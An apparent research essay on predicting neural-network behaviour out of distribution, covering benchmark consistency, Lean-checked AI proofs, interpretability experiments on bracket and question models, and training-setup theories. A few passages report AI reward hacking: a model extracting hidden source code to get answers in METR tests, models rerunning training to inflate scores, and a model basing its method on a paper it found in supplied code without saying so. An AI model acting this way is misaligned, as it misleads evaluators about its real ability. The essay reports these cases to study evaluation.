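Current language models raise a different problem for testers, because a model can score very highly and still fail in ways that are hard to locate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differ only in details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture. On single attempts, the top five of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, and the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent.

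OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is right on 97.8 per cent of single attempts. If its errors were independent, it would get 16 out of 16 attempts right only about 70 per cent of the time. It does so 92.4 per cent of the time, because it repeatedly fails the same few questions.

Those questions are hard to find by testing similar ones. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four versions, it usually failed on only one version and got the other three right every time. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that version, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three combined. A developer who had tested only those three would have had little warning of the failures on the fourth.

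These figures should not be taken as typical failure rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People answered just 90.8 per cent of the original versions correctly. The models are also improving quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7 per cent on the 16-answer measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7 per cent.

But more computation does not fix every kind of error. Visual mistakes made up 73 per cent of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency rose by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

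### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet?

A more demanding test is to ask a model to invent something it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked two models to develop a new way of further training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The group compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods, while Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

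This was a demanding standard, since SDPO is a published success and many human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail as well. Two newer models did not match SDPO's results even though they had probably trained on the paper. The experiment therefore measures skill at carrying out research as well as the ability to go beyond the training data.

It also shows how quickly test material can stop being unfamiliar to new models. SDPO was new to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the later GPT-6 Astra searched the supplied code for its name, then based its method on SDPO without mentioning it. When a model is trained on much of the internet, its developer may be able to search the training data for exact copies of a test question, but finding every translation, paraphrase or puzzle with the same solution is much harder.

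Testers can use material newer than the training data, as Epoch AI did, or keep their questions secret, as Kelly and colleagues do with 432 of their 544. Neither precaution guarantees a new kind of problem, because an unpublished question can closely resemble a published one. The resemblance can also mislead a model. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model solved a well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the changed detail that determined the answer.

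This makes it hard to test the claim that broad data are enough. A defender can credit broad training when a model handles a strange question well, and say the training data did not cover that case when it fails. The opposite claim, that models handle unfamiliar material poorly, can be hard to refute for the same reason. To test either claim, researchers would have to measure how familiar a question is before they know whether the model can answer it.

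### Checking answers instead of understanding the system

Mathematics avoids the problem because a proof can be checked however unfamiliar it is. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since it was posed in 1859, so Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data. This is the best evidence that models can go far beyond their training data without anyone first explaining how their representations formed.

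The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how AI has changed the scale of such work. People took about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

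People still have to make sure the software is checking the right claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false because it allows zeros, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Checking the claim was easier for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted a statement of it in Lean's public library. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

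The checking software could also contain mistakes. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers during 2026. In response, Breitner wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This checker accepted the Riemann proof, as did several independently written checkers.

People can be sure that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true before they can follow the proof, let alone explain how Claude found it. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that every check at the University of Waterloo passed. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is already 265 pages long, but it still relies on thirteen statements that it does not fully prove.

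For theorems, a checker replaces understanding of the prover. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many points, so no amount of testing could establish it, but a proof covers them all. No one has to predict how Claude will handle the next unfamiliar problem, because Lean, a proof checker, will reject a faulty proof.

Most behaviour cannot be checked in this way. Nobody has defined honest advice or sound medical judgement as formally as mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis. Even with such a definition, developers would have to prove that a model meets it on every possible input, or check each action before it takes effect. A doctor could review every diagnosis a network makes, but that would remove much of the reason for using the network. An AI agent that sends messages or changes files on its own may do harm before anyone checks its actions.

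Many tasks fall between these extremes because they have an automatic check that a model can get around. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR counted such cases. In Epoch AI's experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although they wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. By contrast, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

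Relying on testing requires tests that keep up with the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Whether deep understanding is out of reach

The gaps in testing are a reason to seek understanding only if understanding is achievable. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that it can be achieved through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside a trained network. Their essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compares neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following individual molecules.

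Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that advanced models are too large to be captured by an explanation a person can hold in mind. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while the explanation would be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is a compression of at least a billion to one. If so short a description captured what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. A summary can describe the main patterns, but it will lose the unusual cases, which they point out are often the dangerous ones. They add that more than a decade of research on mechanistic interpretability has produced almost nothing of lasting use, and conclude that it should get less of the field's effort.

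The size argument gives strong reason to doubt that a large model can be explained completely, but developers rarely need a complete explanation. To know whether a network uses the hospital's metal token in an X-ray, they need to explain only that behaviour, and the explanation could be short even if one for the whole network would be long.

The argument also applies less clearly to the study of how representations form, because a training procedure is much simpler to describe than the network it produces. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can inspect the architecture, the data and the learning rule, and can record every weight at every step. They accept that these parts interact in very complex ways, so they aim for a theory of broad regularities, much as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature. One person could understand such a theory, but it would mostly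 predict average behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases would still apply, because a developer could know how networks of a certain kind usually generalise without being able to foresee a particular failure.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering rather than relying on tests alone. This is a method of finding meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthening or suppressing them. They say it has already made models more honest and harder to attack, without a detailed account of the mechanism. Developers can use it without knowing how the patterns formed, but they have to look inside the finished network.

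## The view that inspecting the finished network is enough

Representation engineering changes how a finished network behaves. Other researchers want to predict a finished network's behaviour from its internals. They would record its internal activity on familiar inputs, then infer how it will behave on kinds of input that were absent from training. This would require the trained weights and some in-distribution data, but no record of training and no theory of how the representations arose.

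A network's internal activity could reveal more than its test score, because rules that give the same answers on all familiar inputs may still require different intermediate calculations. Lee and colleagues give a hypothetical example from machine translation. An English sentence about a doctor often leaves the doctor's gender open, but the Spanish translation has to mark it. If every doctor in the training data is a man, the network's translations of familiar sentences can't show whether it relies on profession or gender. A researcher who found the two entangled in the network's representations could predict errors about female doctors, and write sentences to test for them, before anyone had seen such an error.

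### Two rules that agree on familiar strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this on real networks, using a bracket task like Wang and Murfet's. A small transformer classifies each string of brackets as true or false, and two rules fit all the training data. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

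| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Familiar (ID) |
| (() | False | False | Familiar (ID) |
| )( | True | False | Unfamiliar (OOD) |

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, 15 of each design, using different random seeds. The designs had one, two or three layers and varied in the number of attention heads (described below) and in weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training. Every network got at least 99 per cent of new strings of the familiar kind right.

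They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but faulty nesting. A network that always follows the nesting rule rejects them all and scores 100 per cent, while one that always relies on counting brackets accepts them all and scores 0. Of the 270 networks, 66 scored exactly 0 and 28 scored at least 90, including three that scored 100. None of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule. In some designs, changing only the random seed for the starting weights or the data order moved the score by more than 90 percentage points.

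A second group consisted of 79 language models, each with about 19 million weights, that turned statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes a question starting with "Does my dog". A model could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because in training these were always the same word. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences. They shared one design and differed essentially only in their random seeds, but on unfamiliar sentences some followed one rule and some the other.

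### A sign of the rule in the attention patterns

An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token, it divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and draws most information from those with the most weight. The bracket networks give their answer at a marker at the end of the string, so Li and colleagues looked at how much weight each head gave to each bracket from that marker.

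They call a bracket a violation if the string up to and including that bracket has more closing brackets than opening ones. In the string "())", the number of opening brackets minus closing ones runs 1, 0, −1, so the third bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its weights on the violations from its weights on the other brackets, whether the violations fall above or below it. Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 on the three brackets pass, because a threshold of 0.5 separates the third from the rest. Weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 fail, because the third weight lies between the other two. They call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

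A network can answer every familiar question without this information by comparing two totals. A hierarchical head is therefore a sign that the network represents nesting even where it doesn't need to. Just before the question begins, the equivalent head in the question models puts more than 0.2 of its attention weight on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences.

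Among the 180 bracket networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68 per cent of the networks that did so had such a head. Li and colleagues note that a transformer can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention. In the question models, 76 per cent of those with the equivalent head followed the main-clause rule, and 85 per cent of those that followed the rule had the head.

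These percentages describe the networks in which Li and colleagues found the pattern. Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on networks held back from the fitting, and compared the hierarchical head with two other predictors. One used 15 simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight, that make no reference to nesting. The other used only the network's depth, number of heads and weight decay, and no measurements of its internals. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random nesting network above a random network of another kind. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

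| Predictor | New networks of familiar designs | Networks of an unseen design |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor had already seen networks of the same design, facts about the training set-up predicted better than inspection did. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, those facts were almost useless, but the internal evidence still had some value. The question models all had the same design, so set-up could not distinguish between them, whereas the head achieved an AUROC of 0.76. Inspection therefore helped most where earlier training runs were least informative, though at an AUROC of about 0.75 many forecasts are still wrong.

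### A rule left over from early training

Eighteen of the bracket networks followed neither rule on unfamiliar strings. They answered true whenever a string began with an opening bracket, and scored about 55 per cent because about 55 per cent of the test strings begin with a closing bracket. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, where it would get only about 75 per cent right because it accepts every true string but also about half of the false ones.

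Li and colleagues suspect that a vestigial circuit is responsible, meaning a mechanism that was useful early in training and remains after the network no longer needs it. On this account, the network learned to suppress the circuit on familiar strings but not on others. The 18 networks that followed the first-bracket rule were all among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded weights. None of the 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay followed the rule. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting also seem to have followed the first-bracket rule earlier in training. Li and colleagues could check individual answers at only five checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and they have not located the circuit.

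This case is awkward for anyone who relies on inspecting the finished network, because the suspected circuit had no detectable effect on familiar answers, and comparing training runs suggested where it came from. But if the circuit exists, it is in the final weights, so a thorough enough inspection could find it. The attention sign would not reveal it, because one-layer networks have no hierarchical heads whichever rule they follow.

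### Patterns that predict a rule without producing it

The obvious explanation for the forecast is that hierarchical heads apply the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this with ablation, which means disabling or replacing part of a network to see what changes. They made every head spread its weight equally over all earlier tokens and left the rest of the network alone. If the heads applied the rule, networks should then have accepted more badly nested strings.

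The effect of the ablation depended on the type of head. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise favours the other brackets. Networks with violation-detecting heads got worse at rejecting bad nesting, while networks with sign-matching heads got better. Sign-matching heads were just as closely associated with the nesting rule, but they had been making the networks worse at applying it. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

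Li and colleagues found this contrast when they classified heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, which an inspector with only familiar data could not do. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to make both types of network worse at nesting. An inspector therefore could not use the head types identifiable in advance to tell which heads helped and which did harm.

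Ablation on familiar data would not have shown it either. Removing all the attention patterns reduced ID accuracy by 0.6 per cent on average, and a network's loss of ID accuracy correlated only weakly (0.24) with its change in OOD accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain back-up mechanisms that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. If so, a researcher who disables a component and sees no effect on ordinary tests has little reason to call it unimportant.

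In the question models, ablating the predictive heads changed the OOD score by less than one percentage point on average and left ID accuracy perfect. The heads predicted the rule but had no measurable role in carrying it out. Li and colleagues say the reversed effect in the bracket networks proves that this can happen, but they do not claim that it is common.

### Predicting and explaining

Many interpretability researchers accept an account of a mechanism only if intervening on it has the expected effect. Li and colleagues agree that this is a good test of a causal explanation, but they argue that a forecast does not need such an explanation. They compare their work to genetics, where studies link red hair to an unusual response to painkillers. Hair colour does not cause the response, but it could still help a doctor predict it. Philosophers of science call this attitude instrumentalism.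 Instrumentalists judge a theory by its predictions, while realists also want it to describe what is really there.

The distinction matters when a developer wants to do more than choose between networks. A developer who adjusted training to produce more hierarchical heads, hoping for more nesting, might get the heads without the rule, just as red hair stops being informative once people dye it. A correlation across networks also depends on how those networks were trained. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 for unseen designs, which suggests that the link weakens as training changes.

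Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They grade four families of methods against these standards and find that none meets all three. Attention analysis does worst, meeting none of them. The bracket and question experiments are evidence that its failing grade for prediction is too harsh, at least for small networks and two known rules.

### Tracing the variable behind an answer

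Huang, Tao and colleagues give causes a much larger role in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They worked mainly with one language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and predicted whether each of its answers was correct.

Their method starts from a simple description of how to solve a task, made up of causal variables. For example, one task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. The variables are whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. The model should answer yes only if both are true.

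To find where the model encodes a variable, Huang and colleagues use interchange interventions, which copy part of the internal activity from one run into another. Suppose the limits are $5 and $10. In the base run the item costs $7, so the model answers yes. In the source run it costs $3, so the lower check fails. If the researchers copy only the result of the lower check from the source run into the base run, the model should now answer no, even though its prompt still gives a price of $7. In symbols, the altered activity is

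r_new = r_base − Πr_base + Πr_source

where r_base and r_source are the activity at one place in the two runs, and Π picks out the part that encodes the variable. A search procedure adjusts Π until as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect.

Counterfactual simulation then uses these swaps to judge new answers. Suppose an unfamiliar prompt asks which country Lyon is in, and the model answers France. The researchers copy the activity that should encode the country into the model's runs on several familiar prompts about other cities, such as Lima and Osaka, which it normally gets right. If the model now answers France to those prompts, its original answer came through the usual variable, and the method predicts that the answer is correct. If the model answers something else, it probably reached its original answer in another way. The score is the share of familiar prompts on which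 the swap produces the original answer. A wrong answer could also pass if the wrong country is clearly encoded, so the method works only to the extent that errors disturb the variable.

Value probing takes less computation. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Huang and colleagues train one on familiar examples to tell a variable's possible values apart, then use the probe's confidence on a new input as the prediction. Low confidence may mean that the activity lies between two values or outside the range of all of them.

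They compared these methods with two common alternatives. One treats the probability that the model gives its own answer as a measure of confidence. The other trains a probe directly on right and wrong answers, without first establishing which activity matters. The five tasks were:

- finding the name that occurs only once in a short story (IOI);
- judging whether a price lies between two limits (PriceTag);
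- naming the country of a city (RAVEL);
- answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU);
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books (UnlearnHP).

Each task had a familiar version and two shifted versions, and the table includes one shifted version per task. Half the answers in each test set were wrong. The figures are again AUROC, which here is the chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one.

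| Task | Change to the prompt | Best alternative | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag | Different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL | Worked examples from one country | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU | Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP | Rephrased instructions | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten shifted versions and improved AUROC by an average of 13.84 per cent over the earlier methods. Its advantage was smallest where Huang and colleagues knew least about how the model solves the task. On familiar MMLU questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except their format, the model's own confidence did slightly better, at 0.810 against 0.785.

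The RAVEL results show that counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence scores can grow with the size of the shift. The prompt gave two example cities from a single country, then asked about a city in another country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely fell, and its confidence predicted its errors as well as counterfactual simulation did. Both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy dropped from 90 to 72 per cent, and the best confidence-based predictor fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

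It is hard to say what is unfamiliar to a model like Llama 3, so Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to the way the task should be solved. Their methods require running the model on the unfamiliar prompt. Developers can use them to flag a doubtful answer for a person to check but, unlike with Li and colleagues' heads, can't use them to predict before deployment how the model will behave.

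### When causes matter for prediction

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to reach its answer can reliably predict whether the answer is right. In their maps of the model's activity, many locations predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but only a few still did on shifted inputs, and those coincided with the causal variables. The score of a probe reading the last token of the IOI prompt fell from 0.822 on familiar prompts to 0.444 on rephrased ones, which is worse than guessing.

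This seems to conflict with the sign-matching heads, which predicted a rule they worked against. But Li and colleagues compare different networks to predict which rule each has learned, and a side effect of learning a rule can reveal it. Huang and colleagues compare answers from one network, whose weights and side effects are the same for every answer. They need to know whether the usual mechanism produced a particular answer, so it makes sense to look at the mechanism.

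Causal influence is not enough for prediction either. Some activity in Llama's early layers strongly affected its answers but was a poor predictor of whether they were right, probably because the model computes those steps equally well whether or not its final answer is right. Li and colleagues' ablations also show that a part's causal role can differ between familiar and unfamiliar data, so a researcher who kept only the heads that mattered on familiar strings would have discarded useful evidence.

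### The shape of image representations

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, also looked for warning signs in image classifiers without tracing any mechanism. They compare their approach to medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease well before they knew the biological details. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. To test how useful each network's representations were for new classes, they froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, using labelled pictures of those classes.

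In the network's last layer before the answer, each picture is a point, and the pictures of one class form a cloud. Let N be the smallest number of dimensions into which one can randomly project the clouds and still have at least an even chance of separating them with flat boundaries. For P classes,

N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

D is the clouds' effective dimension, roughly the number of directions of spread that matter for telling the classes apart. R is their effective radius. Ψ is their utility, a number between 0 and 1 that is low when the network compresses the clouds inefficiently. With two classes, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, a dimension of 9 gives N = 10, and halving the dimension halves N to 5. Reducing the clouds' dimension therefore makes the familiar classes easier to separate.

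Networks that showed the same flattening did worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues report that the correlation between effective dimension and success on new classes ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 across five architectures. They suspect that the networks had specialised too far and relied on a small set of features that suited the ten training classes. All the networks scored between 88 and 95 per cent on familiar test pictures, so ordinary accuracy was little help in predicting which would do badly on new classes. High dimension is a good sign only in networks that have learned the familiar task, because untrained networks also have high dimension and generalise badly.

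Chou and colleagues then tested their method on networks that other people had trained. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers two sets of weights for many image classifiers, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted which set would do better on nine other image datasets, including pictures of flowers, cars and skin conditions. Choosing the set with higher dimension and utility was correct in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73.02 per cent. They reported a success rate of 37.22 per cent for choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

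That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the older weights won 85 of the same 126 comparisons in the published results. Always choosing the older weights would therefore have been right 67 per cent of the time. The measures favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, so their whole advantage over this crude rule came from the fourteenth. They were also wrong in eight of nine cases for the largest vision transformer. The experiment shows that the newer training recipes often made representations less useful for new classes, and that the geometry usually reflected this. It is weaker evidence that geometry can identify the better of two networks in general.

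Which warning sign works also depends on the kind of shift. When Chou and colleagues kept the same classes but corrupted the pictures with noise or pixelation, flattened clouds no longer predicted failure, and ordinary accuracy became the best predictor. A developer would therefore have to know which kind of shift to expect before choosing what to measure.

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) instead compare circuits, the connected parts of a network that together produce its answers for one class. They argue that a robust network should use the same circuit for dogs in photographs as for dogs in sketches, and a different one for horses. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. For example, if the same-class similarities are 0.8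 and 0.9 and the different-class similarities are 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60.

Banerjee and colleagues used their score to rank 48 image classifiers on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by OOD accuracy, compared with 0.58 for CKA, a standard measure of similarity between patterns of activity. They also prove that their ranking converges on the correct one as they sample more visual styles. But the proof assumes that networks with better OOD accuracy have higher scores, which is most of what a developer would want to establish. Their experiments support this assumption but don't prove it. Computing the score also requires comparing circuits across several styles of picture, although they say that it needs only the trained weights.

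ID accuracy can be harder to beat than CKA as a predictor of OOD accuracy. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) developed circuit-based measures for choosing vision transformers before deployment and monitoring them afterwards, both without labels for the new data. The networks were trained on one PACS style and tested on another, for all 12 ordered pairs of styles. Averaging the paper's results over these pairs gives a rank correlation with OOD accuracy of 0.90 for one of the circuit measures and 0.88 for ID accuracy. The circuit measure predicted the size of the differences better, accounting for 86 per cent of the variation in OOD accuracy, compared with 77 per cent for ID accuracy. These networks had very different pretraining and a wide range of ID scores, which makes ID accuracy unusually informative. Circuits might add more when the candidates are equally good on familiar data.

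### What an inspector needs to know beforehand

All this evidence comes from researchers who had some help knowing what to look for. Like Wang and Murfet, Li and colleagues knew both rules in advance, and they could compare hundreds of networks to see which internal patterns went with which rule. Their predictor, based on 15 attention statistics, worked without reference to nesting, but they still had to fit it on networks whose OOD behaviour they had already tested. A company with one new large model has no such set of networks. Li and colleagues expect the approach to be harder to apply to larger networks, partly because single heads matter less in them.

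Huang and colleagues need only one model, but they also need a description of how it solves the task and a set of familiar examples with known answers. They argue that a partial description can be enough, as with the format of multiple-choice questions, and that automated tools may eventually propose descriptions. For an open-ended task such as giving honest advice, nobody has a list of variables to start from. Counterfactual simulation also requires many extra runs of the model for each new answer, and Huang and colleagues lacked the computing power to try it on a version of Llama with 70 billion weights.

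Some evidence suggests that inspectors can manage with less prior knowledge. Li and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and colleagues, who examined a language model's attention patterns on a counting task and used them to construct an input that misled the model, much as a visual illusion misleads a person. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a way to find shortcuts in vision transformers without knowing the subject matter. The method trains a more readable substitute for parts of the network, then reads links between concepts directly from the learned weights. If this works reliably, an inspector could discover that a classifier links cows to grass without suspecting it beforehand. The inspector would still depend on the substitute, and a simplified model can match the original on familiar pictures but mislead on others.

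## The view that the training set-up predicts extrapolation without inspecting the network

Some researchers think the architecture, the task and the training history are enough to predict how a network will extrapolate. If they are right, nobody has to examine the network's representations, because the training set-up limits what it can do on out-of-distribution data. This would help developers who are still deciding how to train a network, since they can't inspect it until it has been trained.

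In the bracket experiments, facts about the training set-up predicted a network's rule well only for designs that Li and colleagues had already tried, because the predictor was effectively a table of past results. A theory of why a set-up produces a behaviour might do better.

### Straight lines outside the data

The simplest such theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so its graph is two straight pieces that meet at a hinge. A network with one layer of these units adds up many such graphs, each tilted and shifted by the weights, so its own graph is also made of straight pieces and can bend only at the hinges.

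For example, three units are enough for a rough copy of x²:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2)

This function stays within 0.25 of x² between 0 and 3. Beyond its last hinge, at x = 2, it is a straight line with a slope of 5.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 100 | 10,000 |
| f(x) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 44 | 494 |

Adding units would reduce the error between 0 and 3 but would not fix the failure outside that range. A network that matched x² almost perfectly up to 3, and had no hinges beyond, would continue in a straight line with a slope of about 6, giving about 51 at x = 10 instead of 100.

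Every ReLU network eventually becomes straight in this way because it has a finite number of hinges, but this can happen far outside the data, depending on where the weights put the hinges. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent quickly approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. The prediction therefore depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

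The theory also suggests how to change a network so that it extrapolates better. Xu and colleagues found that networks whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well. They made a similar point about finding the shortest route on a road map. The standard algorithm repeatedly adds the length of a road to a distance and keeps the smallest total. Adding is linear but taking a minimum is not, so a network extrapolates better if its architecture takes the minimum and leaves only the adding to be learned. Developers can use this approach only when they know the form of the right answer, which they don't for most of what large networks do.

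### Longer inputs

For transformers, the most developed theories of this kind concern input length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer trained on short inputs tends to generalise to longer ones if a short program in the language RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L contains only operations that suit a transformer, such as finding earlier tokens that match the current one, and restricts arithmetic on token positions.

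Copying a string without repeated symbols has a short RASP-L program. Suppose the string is "c a d b" and the network has just copied "a". It can find the original "a" and output the symbol after it, "d". This method does not depend on the length of the string, and the circuit for repeated phrases in Wang and Murfet's small language model works in much the same way. In "a b a c", however, "b" follows the first "a" and "c" follows the second, so the network also has to keep track of its place. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, transformers could copy strings longer than those they were trained on only when no symbol repeated.

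A related language, C-RASP, makes the theory more exact. Its programs count the earlier symbols that meet a condition, then add and compare the counts. They can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s (majority), but not whether the number of 1s is odd (parity). *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with a suitable C-RASP program, assuming an idealised form of training that picks the simplest solution. In its experiments, ordinary transformers generalised to longer inputs on majority but not on parity.

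*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) tested a finer prediction, the number of layers a transformer needs to generalise to longer inputs. It proved that C-RASP programs can do more with each further level of nested counting, where one count depends on others. The theory correctly predicted the number of layers needed for a family of tasks that require such counting, at least for transformers without built-in information about position.

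The same reasoning may explain why none of Li and colleagues' one-layer bracket networks learned the nesting rule. To apply that rule, a network has to count the places where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, and check that there are none. This means counting the results of other counts, which suggests that the network needs at least two layers. But C-RASP can express both rules, so it does not show which one a deeper network will learn, and networks of the same design learned different ones.

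### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Training history matters more for systems that act. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent tries out actions, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

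In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent on unfamiliar inputs but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. This can happen even when the reward is exactly right, because the intended and unintended goals earn the same reward in training. It is a form of underspecification with a more worrying kind of failure, since the agent uses all its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict the goals of small agents from their training history. The agents were convolutional networks with 4.8 million weights. Each agent saw a picture of a maze on an 8 × 8 grid and could move up, down, left or right. It received a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. Every episode used a new maze and ended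 after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the object.

The target objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), giving 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then copied each agent and trained each copy further on one of the eight red or black objects, which gave another 96 agents. A further group trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the total to 298 agents.

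To find out which objects the agents had learned to prefer, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran every agent 100 times on each pair. Training had not specified how an agent should choose, since a reward only for reaching red crosses does not favour a blue cross over a red ring.

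### Consistent preferences

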